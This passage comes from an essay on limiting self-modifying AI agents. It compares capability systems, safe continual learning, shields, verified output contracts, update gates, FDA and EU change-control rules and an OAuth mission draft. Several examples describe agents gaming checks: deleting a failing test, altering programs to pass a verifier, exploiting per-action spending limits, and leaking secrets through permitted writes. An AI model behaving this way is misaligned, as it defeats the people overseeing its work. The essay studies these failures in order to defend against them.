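Qin and colleagues also object that capability systems assume the holder of the permissions is fixed. This objection is weaker against enforcement than against the original decision to grant the permissions. A system that checks capabilities will refuse an unlisted action whether or not the holder has changed. But the developer chose the list with a particular agent in mind. Permission to delete temporary files may be sensible for an agent that reliably recognizes them but reckless for a later version that has learned a bad rule about what counts as temporary.

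Capabilities also can't limit an agent to good uses of a permission. An agent that can write to the repository can repair the fault, but it can also delete the test that revealed it. The developer could make the test files read-only, but the agent could still write a bad repair that happens to pass the test. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. The same must be true of agents writing bad skills for themselves.

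A fixed set of permissions, like any narrow grant, may also be too small. If the cause of the failure is in a second repository that nobody thought of, an agent without a capability for it has to stop, whereas an officer under mission command would probably look there. Software that could work out the right set from a description of the task would help, but that is a difficult problem.

### Agent libOS

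*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a capability system for agents that rewrite parts of themselves. The system is a layer of software between the agent and the computer's resources. Its guiding principle is that an agent "may change what it can ask for" but can't thereby change what it is authorized to affect or where its information may go. A new skill, a new subagent or a tool the agent has written can add to the actions the agent may request, but none of them adds a permission over anything that already exists. If the agent creates something new, it may receive a capability for that.

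An operation goes ahead only if it meets all of these conditions:

> the process is active **and** a capability covers the operation **and** the task's ceiling allows it **and** a policy or a person approves it **and** enough of the budget remains **and** the operation runs through one of the system's own basic functions

Because every condition has to hold, a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability, and a broad capability can't override a narrow ceiling. The operator writes the task's ceiling, and each subagent gets the same ceiling or a narrower one. If the operator doesn't write one, the system records the permissions it issued at the start, but that record doesn't limit what the operator may grant later.

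The system checks information separately. Data carries labels that show where it came from and how sensitive it is, and when the agent combines data, the result takes the highest sensitivity of its parts. The system doesn't drop a label just because the model seems to have ignored that part of the data. In the search example, the error log's label would stay with the text when the agent put it in the search box. If the operator had marked the log as sensitive and hadn't cleared the package site to receive such data, the system would block the search. For some destinations, the operator can allow a person to approve sending one exact message, once.

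Tools the agent writes go through the same checks as built-in ones. Starting a copy of the agent from a checkpoint doesn't restore permissions that were revoked after the checkpoint was saved. Otherwise, the agent could regain them by returning to an earlier version of itself.

Zhang first tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, some of which involved attempts to gain access by activating skills, running self-written tools or starting subagents. The full system carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorized, and refused nothing that it should have allowed. A simple wrapper that passed tool calls straight through carried out 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorized, and adding a confirmation step didn't reduce that number. Zhang also removed parts of the full system one at a time. Without attenuation when an agent starts a copy of itself, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorized. Without the separation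 between agents' memory areas, 2 of 121 were.

The scripts determined every action in these tests, so the tests show that the checks work against known attempts, but not whether a capable agent would find a way around them. The wrappers were also deliberately simple, so the comparison with them is less impressive than the one with the weakened versions of the system itself.

Zhang also ran a real model 12 times on four kinds of work: maintaining a repository, handling a refund in a customer portal, reconciling research sources and analyzing data. The portal and the research sources contained planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. The agent completed the task safely in all 12 runs. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model configuration, and none of the tests followed an agent that accumulated skills over weeks of work.

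Git, the program developers use to track changes to code, shows how difficult it is to keep an agent's reachable effects close to its permissions. Git has so many options that an agent allowed to run it freely can use it to start other programs or send data to new destinations. Agent libOS therefore offers a fixed set of Git operations and checks each one, so permission to use a repository isn't enough to send secrets from it to a remote server. But if the operator also lets the agent run a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python, code in that interpreter can call Git directly with all the rights of the user's account. Zhang advises anyone who can't accept that risk to isolate the agent more strongly.

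## The safe-learning view: bound the changes the agent may undergo

An agent that has only the permissions it needs can still learn to use them badly, for instance by picking up a wrong rule about which files are temporary. Researchers in safe continual learning try to prevent this by limiting the learning itself. A continual learner keeps adapting to new tasks or conditions while in use, and a safe one stays within stated limits as it adapts. Most of this research concerns robots and simulated vehicles, but some designers of language-model agents now use similar methods.

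Chen and colleagues break an agent's learning into steps. The agent does a task and receives feedback. An update mechanism turns the record of the task and feedback into candidate changes, such as a new note or a revised skill, and a selection rule picks one or none. The system then commits the change, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. A designer can try to influence what the agent learns, restrict what any changed version can do, or stop a bad change before it takes effect.

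### Learning under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more of a numerical reward. A common way to make this safer is to record a cost as well and limit it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, writes the problem in essentially this form:

> choose the policy π that maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

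The *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and *n* is the number of steps in the task. At each step, the reward *r* measures how useful the action was, and the cost *c*, which is never negative, measures how much harm it did. *E* is the expected value, or the average over many runs under the same policy. The limit *d* is the highest average total cost per run that the designer will accept. Many algorithms enforce this limit by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and raising the weight while the average cost is above *d*.

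*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives each task its own reward, costs and limits. While the agent learns a new task, it must respect the limits of that task and every earlier one, and it may lose only a little of the reward it earned on the earlier tasks.

A mission could be a task in this sense. The developer of the coding agent might count one unit of cost for each minute of test time on a shared server, with *d* set to 10 for a diagnosis during working hours and 200 for an overnight job. Changes to shared code could be a separate cost, with a limit of 0 for a diagnosis and a higher one for a repair. Since costs can't be negative, the average can be zero only if the agent practically never makes such a change. With separate limits, the developer also doesn't have to decide how many minutes of server time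 are as bad as one unwanted edit. But the agent can only learn to avoid costs that the system records, and a leak of customer data that nobody notices has a recorded cost of zero.

Coursey and colleagues tested eight algorithms, each trained with five random seeds, on simulated robots whose circumstances changed abruptly. A running robot lost a leg or got it back every million steps, while its speed limit stayed the same. A robot arm had to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in the way.

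None of the algorithms reliably combined safety, performance and memory of earlier tasks. In the arm test, a standard safe-learning algorithm called constrained policy optimization succeeded 85% of the time, but its violations jumped when it moved from the faucet to the button and again when it later returned to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues developed, discourages changes to the weights that mattered most on earlier tasks and subtracts five times the violation score from the reward. It avoided these jumps but succeeded only 14% of the time. It did better with the running robot, where its total violation score was 393, compared with 7,368 for an ordinary algorithm, though its reward was about a fifth lower.

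These results suggest that an agent may be most likely to break a limit just after it starts a new kind of mission, when the developer also knows least about how it will behave. The simulated robots learned their skills largely from scratch, so a language model with extensive earlier training might not forget a limit so easily. Safe EWC uses a fixed penalty instead of a limit *d*, so a developer couldn't simply give it a different allowance for each mission.

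### From an average to a limit on each action

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters. Suppose the limit, *d*, is 1 and deleting a company's main database has a cost of 1,000. An agent that deletes the database once in a thousand runs and otherwise does no harm meets the limit. Its average cost is the same as that of an agent that does trivial harm, with a cost of 1, in every run.

Tomashevskiy's system, LILAC+, turns the overall limit, *d*, into a limit on each action. It subtracts the cost so far from *d* and, in the simplest version, divides the remainder by the number of steps left. If *d* is 10 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 6 with 10 steps left, the limit for the next action is 0.4. The system replaces any action whose predicted cost exceeds its limit. As long as the predictions are right and an acceptable action is always available, the total stays within *d* on every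 run, so the agent can't delete the database.

LILAC+ also forecasts changes in its surroundings. It lowers the limit when it expects greater danger, or when conditions may change faster than the agent can adapt. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, it had fewer safety violations than systems with fixed limits or none, while earning a competitive reward. Tomashevskiy cautions that this one driving task doesn't establish safety in other domains. The method depends heavily on predicting harm correctly. If a coding agent's system mistakes the main database for a test copy, it will predict little harm and allow the agent to delete it.

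### Shields and fallbacks

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Its designer first works out a *safe set* of states, each with at least one available action that leads only to states in the set. The shield allows actions that keep the system in the set and replaces any other action with one of these. If the system starts inside the safe set, it stays there no matter what the controller has learned.

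Safeguards must block actions that make later harm unavoidable, as well as those that cause harm immediately. A car speeding toward a wall has left the safe set once it can no longer brake in time, even if it hasn't hit anything yet.

The *Simplex* architecture, developed in the 1990s for control systems, uses two controllers. A complex controller runs the system while it stays in a region from which a simple, verified controller can recover it. If the system is about to leave that region, a switch hands control to the simple controller. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can keep learning without a new approval after each change, which suits an agent whose future versions nobody can examine in advance.

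The coding agent's safe set might include every state in which the developer can still restore the original repository and no data has left the machine. The fallback would be to restore the last saved copy and stop. With that fallback available, the agent could make any changes to its working copy of the repository. No fallback can take back an email, so the shield would have to block it before the agent sends it. Stopping isn't always safe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

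A shield needs a way to predict what an action will do. The robot system in *D-World* (2026) tests each short sequence of actions in a simulated copy of the scene before the robot carries it out. While the robot moves, the system compares the robot's measured position and grip with the prediction and stops the robot if they differ too much. This check can catch errors in the simulation, but only after the robot has started to move.

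Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, object that a shield can hide the fact that an agent has forgotten how to behave safely. The agent may keep proposing dangerous actions that the shield replaces, and the problem becomes visible only when someone uses the agent without the shield. A developer could partly address this by recording how often the shield intervenes and treating a sudden rise after an update as a reason to reject the update.

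### Output contracts in SEVerA

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents built from language models. A planning model writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each call to a language model has a *contract*, a formal condition that the output must satisfy. The system checks each output when the agent runs. If an output fails, the system calls the model again with a list of the conditions it missed. After five failures, it runs a fallback, a small conventional program that the verifier has already shown to satisfy the contract. Neither the check nor the fallback depends on the model's weights, so the contract still holds after further training.

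In one test, agents had to add annotations to a program so that the verifier could prove it correct. An agent could cheat by changing the program, so the contract required everything except the annotations to stay the same. The fallback returned the program unaltered, which was harmless but usually useless. On HumanEvalDafny, a set of these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own broke the rule in 8.1% of cases and an existing hand-built agent did so in 4.0%. SEVerA never broke it and solved 97.0% of the problems, compared with 86.9% for the hand-built agent.

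The researchers also tested customer service for an airline, using a small open model, Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Requests resolved | Conversations that broke a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA with constraints | 52.6% | 0% |

The constraints improved performance as well as safety. According to Banerjee and colleagues, performance improved because the constraints excluded programs that rely on shortcuts from the search for a good agent. Even so, the final agent failed to resolve almost half of the requests, and the fallback produced the final output in 21.6% of cases.

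The experiments provide less evidence about learning during use, because all of the learning came before the final tests. Banerjee and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged for the annotation and customer-service tasks. They trained the weights for a set of math problems, which raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% without any violations. The proofs also assume that people have supplied correct checking programs and described them accurately. Within those limits, SEVerA's guarantee covers versions of the model that don't exist yet, which ordinary testing can't do.

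### Update gates

Many useful changes are hard to cover with a formal contract. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of a good skill for diagnosing software failures. An *update gate* instead runs a set of tests on a changed version before it is used for real work. If the new version passes, the system activates it. Otherwise, the system keeps the old one.

*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a gate for changes that a model proposes to its own harness. The system looks for recurring failures in records of past runs, and the model suggests small edits, each aimed at a particular cause. The system tests the edits on held-out tasks and keeps those that improve performance without making other results unacceptably worse.

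Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, set out a stricter procedure for robots. The system can revise its rules for selecting information, its task templates, its choice of skills and its methods of recovering from failure, but not the weights of its models. Each proposed revision names the part it changes, the records that prompted it, the intended effect and the version to return to if it fails. A revision has to meet all of these conditions:

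- It preserves the existing rules on safety and evidence.
- It does no worse on a fixed set of designated checks.
- It improves a measure chosen in advance.
- It has authorization for release.

The fixed checks include ordinary tasks as well as outdated evidence, repeated requests, interrupted runs and two tasks competing for the same equipment. The program that proposes revisions can't weaken the conditions for accepting them, because making the checks easier might otherwise be the easiest way to pass.

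New versions become available only between missions, and a running mission keeps the version it started with. This would prevent Cursor's model from changing partway through a developer's long session. The drawback is that a robot on an all-day mission can't use what it learned in the morning until its next mission.

Wang and colleagues ran the robot system in a real building, where a four-legged robot responded to a spoken request by walking to a storage area, photographing it, sending a report, returning and describing what it had found. This took about 260 seconds. The gate is a plausible design, but they haven't yet reported an experiment in which the robot improved itself through it. They describe how to run one, by comparing the old and new versions, with the same model and skills, on tasks that weren't used to produce the revision.

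If an approved update later causes trouble, the system can roll back to the last accepted version. To do this properly, it must save every part that can change, including memory and skills. Suppose a coding agent uses a faulty skill for a week and writes several notes based on the results. If the developer removes only the skill, the notes may lead the agent to repeat the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad update, or on whether the agent remains safe once it starts learning again. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done to the outside world.

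### How many tests a gate needs

Suppose a gate tests a changed agent on 299 independent tasks, drawn at random from the kind of work it will do, and accepts the change only if the agent never breaks a limit. An agent that breaks a limit on 1% of tasks has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance of passing, or about 4.95%. With 298 tasks, the chance would be just over 5%, so 299 is the smallest number of tasks without a violation that can show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1%.

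An agent that keeps learning will go through the gate many times. Suppose it proposes 30 updates, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and each takes 299 new tests. The chance that the gate rejects all of them is (1 − 0.0495)³⁰, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. Real updates won't all be this bad, but a system that keeps generating variations until one passes will sometimes get a bad update through by chance.

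To reduce that 78% to 5%, the developer would need about 635 clean tests for each update, or roughly 19,000 in total. The stricter test would also block many good updates. A version with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the 299-test gate about 26% of the time and the 635-test gate about 47%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since an agent that does 100 tasks a day would break a limit about once a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

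The tests also have to be independent. If a developer rewords one task 299 times, the agent may pass every rewording for the same reason. Fixed tests are useful for comparing versions of the agent, but they become less informative once the agent has learned from failing them. The developer therefore needs a supply of new tests, which may cost more than the learning.

SEVerA's airline test had fewer than 40 conversations. By the same arithmetic, finding no violations would only show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below about 8%. SEVerA's formal checks are stronger evidence because they compare every tool call with the policy before the system carries it out.

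Approving updates one at a time can fail for another reason. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that if an agent with a budget of 100 splits into two approved successors, they may be able to spend 200 between them.

### What the tests leave out

More tests don't help if they all miss the same problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, the robot had to walk a circuit of about 19 meters and return to its starting point. It began 0.23 meters from the goal, and the system counted anything within 0.40 meters as an arrival. A test that checked only the final position would have passed a robot that never moved. The system also required the robot to leave and come back, and it went as far as 6.2 meters away before returning.

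Designers can add a test whenever they find a gap like this, and records of real failures are a good place to look for gaps. A formal contract covers every input, including those nobody thought to test, but only for the property that someone wrote down. SEVerA's designers knew that agents might cheat by altering the programs, so it caught agents that did. Tests and contracts would both miss a harmful habit that nobody had thought of.

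For this reason, a gate works best alongside permission limits, which still hold if a harmful update gets through. The gate is then needed mainly to catch misuse of the permissions the agent has.

### Updates that affect other tasks

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training on one can change its behavior on another. Notes and skills can have similar effects if the agent applies them too widely. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that even experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe.

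Anisimov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid world called Frozen Lake, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained the agent on one arrangement of holes, retrained it on another, then tested it on the first again. After ordinary retraining, 10% of its runs on the first arrangement were safe. A method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and their method, SafeAdapt, raised it to 100%. All three methods were fully successful on the new arrangement, so preserving safety on the old one didn't reduce performance on the new one in this experiment.

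SafeAdapt limits how far each weight may move. Before retraining, it calculates a range around each weight such that any combination of values within the ranges still leads to safe choices on the first task. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

The method checks a whole range at once by using a condition on the probabilities of the agent's moves. Suppose an agent in a dangerous position has two safe moves with a combined probability of more than two-thirds. The likelier safe move must then have a probability of more than one-third, while all the unsafe moves together have less than one-third, so the agent's top choice is safe. With *k* safe moves, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1). The method calculates a lower bound on the safe moves' combined probability across the permitted ranges, so the guarantee doesn't depend on testing a sample of updates.

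However, the guarantee holds only if the designer can list every dangerous position and its safe moves, and the agent always takes its top choice. Making such a list is feasible on a small grid but not for an agent that reads arbitrary text. The method also protects only the task for which the designer calculated the ranges, so the new task needs its own safeguards. On a larger grid, performance on the new task fell modestly, and Anisimov and colleagues note that the permitted region may not contain any version of the agent that does the new task well.

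Notes and skills are easier to keep separate than weights. A developer could label each skill with the kind of mission for which it passed the gate, and have the harness load it only for missions of that kind. A skill for diagnosing failed tests then wouldn't be loaded for release work until someone had tested it there. The agent couldn't apply a good idea to other kinds of missions right away, but a mistake in one skill would affect fewer missions.

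## How medical-device and EU rules approve changes in advance

An update gate tests each change to an agent as it comes up. Under existing medical-device and EU rules, some changes can be approved before a product goes on sale. The maker describes the changes it expects and how it will keep them safe, and changes that stay within that description need no new approval.

### The FDA's change control plan

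Makers of medical devices generally need new authorization from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every few months would have to keep applying. To avoid this, the maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

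The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency wants in such a plan for a device that uses AI. It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA reissued it in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same basic requirements in the new version, and a newsletter from The FDA Group reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

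One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the plan, the *description of modifications*, would state this change and the performance the new version must reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. Suitable changes include better accuracy from new data of the same type, compatibility with more makes of scanner, and better results for a group of patients the approved use already covers. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every device will get the same update, and whether a person or the software itself will apply it.

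The second part, the *modification protocol*, covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker must set the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data away from the model's developers. The new alarm software would have to give significantly fewer false alarms while still catching nearly as many dangerous episodes as the original. If it fails and the maker can't show that the cause lies outside the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

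The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose the original software catches 95% of dangerous episodes, and the protocol accepts any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last. After five updates, the software might catch only 90%. If the protocol also requires every version to stay within one point of the original, the figure can't fall below 94%. An agent that rewrites its own skills could decline just as gradually, so its update gate should keep the originally approved version for comparison.

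The third part, the *impact assessment*, covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Agents need this kind of check too, because two new skills that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, software for planning cancer treatment, appears to be a recent example of a device with a change control plan. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), a post on a health-technology blog, presents the software's clearance as a way for medical AI to evolve without restarting the approval process. Such plans exist for that purpose, but the word "self-updating" in a headline is weak evidence that the software installs its own updates. The FDA's guidance doesn't say how many plans the agency has authorized, only that interest has been strong and that most submissions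 with plans were for devices that use machine learning.

### Changes outside the plan

In the guidance's example, the maker of the alarm software retrains it and finds that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but has to apply again, because the plan covers only detecting instability that has already started and includes no method for testing predictions. The software's new ability doesn't extend its authorization, which fits the distinction Zhang and Zhang draw between an agent's competence and its authority.

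Another hypothetical product analyzes photographs of skin lesions for primary-care providers. Its plan lets the maker extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan doesn't cover thermal cameras, or a version for patients to use themselves, which would introduce risks that nobody has assessed.

A maker can also go outside a plan by making a planned change in the wrong way. In a third example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as the plan allows. But the maker can't use the reference standard named in the protocol for judging whether the recommendations are right, so it substitutes another. The maker therefore needs a new authorization.

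If a change isn't in the plan, the maker checks whether the ordinary rules require a new submission, since minor changes may need only internal documentation. If a submission is required, the maker can ask the FDA to authorize the changed device, a changed plan or both, and must wait for the decision before going ahead. If the maker departs from the plan without authorization, the device is generally considered legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

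Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, so a maker can't relax a test that its new version has failed. Wang and colleagues' robot system has a similar rule.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, as presented in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment, even if only the organization already using the system will use the changed version.

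The paragraph makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. This description partly overlaps with an FDA plan, but the Act gives much less detail on how to test each change.

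*Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, describes a modification as substantial if it may affect the system's compliance with the Act or if it changes the system's intended purpose. A new operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance. The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and keeps adjusting how much each skill counts based on recruiters' feedback. The software can keep making these adjustments if the company specified and assessed their range beforehand. If it begins to score recorded interviews, which nobody planned for, it probably needs a new assessment because its accuracy and fairness may have changed. If an employer starts using it to choose whom to dismiss, its purpose has changed even if its code is the same. An agent that reorganizes its own workflow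 or adds subagents could arguably be changing its software architecture, so its provider would be wise to include such changes in the first assessment.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It may therefore decide both which changes to allow in advance and whether its safeguards are good enough, although public authorities can investigate later. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a change control plan before the maker can use it.

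These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, so it is too early to know how strictly anyone will interpret "pre-determined".

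### Learning without a human release step

Both sets of rules can allow a system to update itself without a person approving each update, but people must define and assess the range of changes beforehand. The EU's exception is written for self-updating systems, since the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

The FDA is more cautious. It says it will consider plans for automatic updates, which it also calls "continuous learning", but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set "guardrails" to define the range of these updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. In the guidance's examples, the maker develops and tests the changes, so the examples give little idea of what the FDA would accept from a device that updates itself. The FDA also notes that federal quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve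 design changes, but it doesn't explain how they would do this for continuous updates.

Updates that differ from one device to another are also harder to test. The ventilator plan lets the maker adapt the software to conditions at particular hospitals, and the FDA wants such plans to state what local conditions justify a change. An agent that keeps its own notes for each user may soon have as many versions as users. The maker couldn't test each one, so it would need to show that any notes the agent might save within the plan's limits are safe.

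### Approving a product and authorizing a task

Neither the FDA nor the EU rules would normally cover a coding agent, but a developer could borrow their method. A plan might allow the agent to rewrite its local test routine to make it faster. Under the protocol, the developer's system would run the old and new routines on 300 earlier versions of the code and accept the new one only if it found the same failures. The impact assessment would consider whether the new routine might interfere with the agent's other skills. The plan wouldn't cover a routine that sends code to an online service, so the agent would have to ask for permission. Researchers on authorization propose a similar idea, the *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change an agent can undergo while a grant of permission remains valid.

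Such a plan would be more precise about change than the mission order for the failed test, which lets the agent find another way but doesn't specify how anyone should check it. But the plan would leave out most of what the order contains. The FDA authorizes a device for an intended use, such as detecting instability in intensive-care patients. That authorization covers many patients and hospitals and doesn't expire when one patient goes home, whereas a mission-scoped grant covers a single task. Under the plan alone, an agent that changed only in approved ways could still release software when the developer had asked only for a diagnosis.

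An approved intended use can also cover tasks that vary a lot. A skill that works safely on a small test project may be dangerous on a company's billing system, though both jobs count as "software maintenance". A developer who relied on product approval alone would have to make the approved use very narrow or accept that the agent's permissions fit some tasks badly. It makes more sense for a change plan to define which versions of an agent are acceptable, and for a separate grant to define what an acceptable version may do for the current task.

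### When nobody can list the changes

The main criticism of these rules is that a plan can permit only the changes its writers foresaw. That restriction is reasonable for a model that a company retrains on more images of the same kind, but it is a much bigger problem for an agent valued mainly for finding methods nobody thought of.

Generative AI also changes in ways that are hard to list in advance. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a generative AI device may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without any discrete modification that would trigger a new check. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the company supplying the underlying model may also update it. The device maker may not have planned that change or even know about it.

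The existing rules address the criticism by requiring unforeseen changes to go back for review if they are significant enough. The FDA says it would struggle to judge most changes to a device's approved uses in advance, so it generally wants them kept out of plans, though it acknowledges that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes. Sending changes back for review works well for a device that can stay on its last authorized version while the maker applies. An agent could likewise keep using its old skill while someone reviews the new one, but if it proposes changes every day, the reviewers will soon become a bottleneck.

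The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026, asks whether regulators should instead assess these devices somewhat as they assess doctors. Medical examiners test a doctor's general competence rather than every case that might arise, and the doctor then works under supervision and faces periodic reassessment. For a device, the tests would cover abilities such as recognizing emergencies, staying within its approved role and, for agents, stopping for human approval before irreversible actions.

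After a change, the maker would test the device again for the same abilities. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that the agency sees a change control plan as one way to arrange this. The plan could then focus on what must stay true after any change, which is easier to write down than every possible change. As with any set of tests, retesting would miss problems that the tests don't cover.

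The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Makers might repeat the tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics favors this approach, which would also save its clients money, and has suggested running a test every night to detect changes that a model supplier hasn't announced. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody predicted, but some patients may be harmed before it does. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to start using a new skill and check its results afterward. This is acceptable for work that the developer can undo, but not for deleting a customer's data.

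The discussion paper isn't policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do all this. Lenz notes that the agency has previously said monitoring after release can make up for uncertainty before it, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

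## Can a task be turned into a set of permissions?

Developers describe tasks in words, but the software that enforces a grant's limits needs a list of resources and actions. Mission command requires a translation from one to the other if an order is to constrain the agent even when the agent misreads it. A capability system requires the same translation to determine which capabilities to grant.

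### The OAuth Mission draft

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a person's account on an online service without learning the password. The person approves a general permission, such as "read your calendar", and an authorization server issues the program an access token that the service accepts.

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, objects that OAuth keeps no record of the task a person approved. Each token may be valid, but nothing links it to the others or stops it from working once the person no longer wants the task done. McGuinness proposes a remedy in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards. This first version is dated July 6, 2026, expires in January 2027, and may change a lot.

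The process starts when the agent's software submits a *mission intent*, a structured statement of the goal, the resources the task needs and an expiry date. It may also include limits in plain words, success criteria and a proposed list of permissions. In the draft's main example, an agent's task is to reconcile a company's third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. The authorization server treats the whole statement as an untrusted proposal.

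From the intent, the server derives an *authority set*, which lists resources, permitted actions and limits. One entry in the example lets the agent read invoices issued from July to September, and another lets it write journal entries of up to $500. The draft doesn't standardize how servers do this, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same intent. When different vendors' systems work together, McGuinness recommends starting from the permissions the agent's software proposes and removing whatever the server's policy doesn't allow. The same intent and the same version of the policy must then produce the same result. A server may instead have a language model write the permissions from free text, but then the same text may produce different permissions.

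Next, a person approves the mission. McGuinness requires the server to show this person the authority set, not the goal alone, because nothing guarantees that the derived permissions match the goal.

The server then computes two *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes. One covers the intent and the other the authority set, so an auditor can tell if anyone later altered the recorded task or its permissions. The hashes are separate because a service may need to verify the permissions without seeing the task. An auditor can't tell from them whether the approver understood the screen, or even whether the screen was accurate.

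Each token issued for the mission carries the permitted actions with their limits, the mission's identifier and the hash of the authority set. A service can enforce the limits from the token alone, and it must refuse any request whose token contains a limit it can't enforce. But older services read only OAuth's general permissions, so the agent could post a $5,000 adjustment through an older service.

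The server issues and renews tokens only while the mission is active. After the mission expires or someone revokes it, the agent can still use the tokens it already has until they expire, which takes up to five minutes in the draft's example. A service can avoid this delay by checking the mission's state with the server at each request. The forwarder in a capability system cuts off access immediately, but every request has to pass through it.

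### What the subset rule can't compare

An agent often needs a token for only part of its mission. The draft's *subset rule* decides whether the server may issue one. In outline, an entry *A* in the new token is within an entry *B* in the approved authority set if:

> *A*'s resources are all within *B*'s, **and** *A*'s actions are all within *B*'s, **and** every limit in *B* also appears in *A*, with a value at least as strict

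A token for reading only August's invoices passes, while tokens for posting $600 adjustments or reading invoices with no date limit fail. This is attenuation applied to tokens, and it also limits what the agent can delegate. In the example, a subagent can receive permission to read invoices but not to write journal entries, because the approved entry for writing doesn't allow delegation. Nothing the agent learns can widen the authority set without a new approval, for instance through a successor mission.

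The rule compares permissions with other permissions, so it can't check whether an action serves the mission's purpose. In the example, one criterion for success is that every adjustment refers to a source invoice. The server shows this criterion to the approver and records it, but the draft forbids using it to decide what the agent may do. An agent that posts baseless adjustments of $499 therefore stays within its authority. The $500 limit also applies to each adjustment separately, so the agent could post 200 of these, for a total of $99,800. An experimental companion draft adds cumulative limits.

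McGuinness has a good reason for not letting the stated purpose affect what the software enforces. The permissions are fixed once a person has approved them, so a malicious web page can't expand the mission. But the stated purpose is the equivalent of a commander's intent, which the U.S. Army considers the most important part of an order. McGuinness accepts that the draft is sufficient only for low-risk work and that consequential actions need a separate check when the agent takes them.

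The draft also has no way to control how information moves between permitted actions. If an agent may read secrets and write documents, it can write the secrets into the documents. The labels in Agent libOS address this problem, but the subset rule can't express it.

### If somebody gets the permissions right

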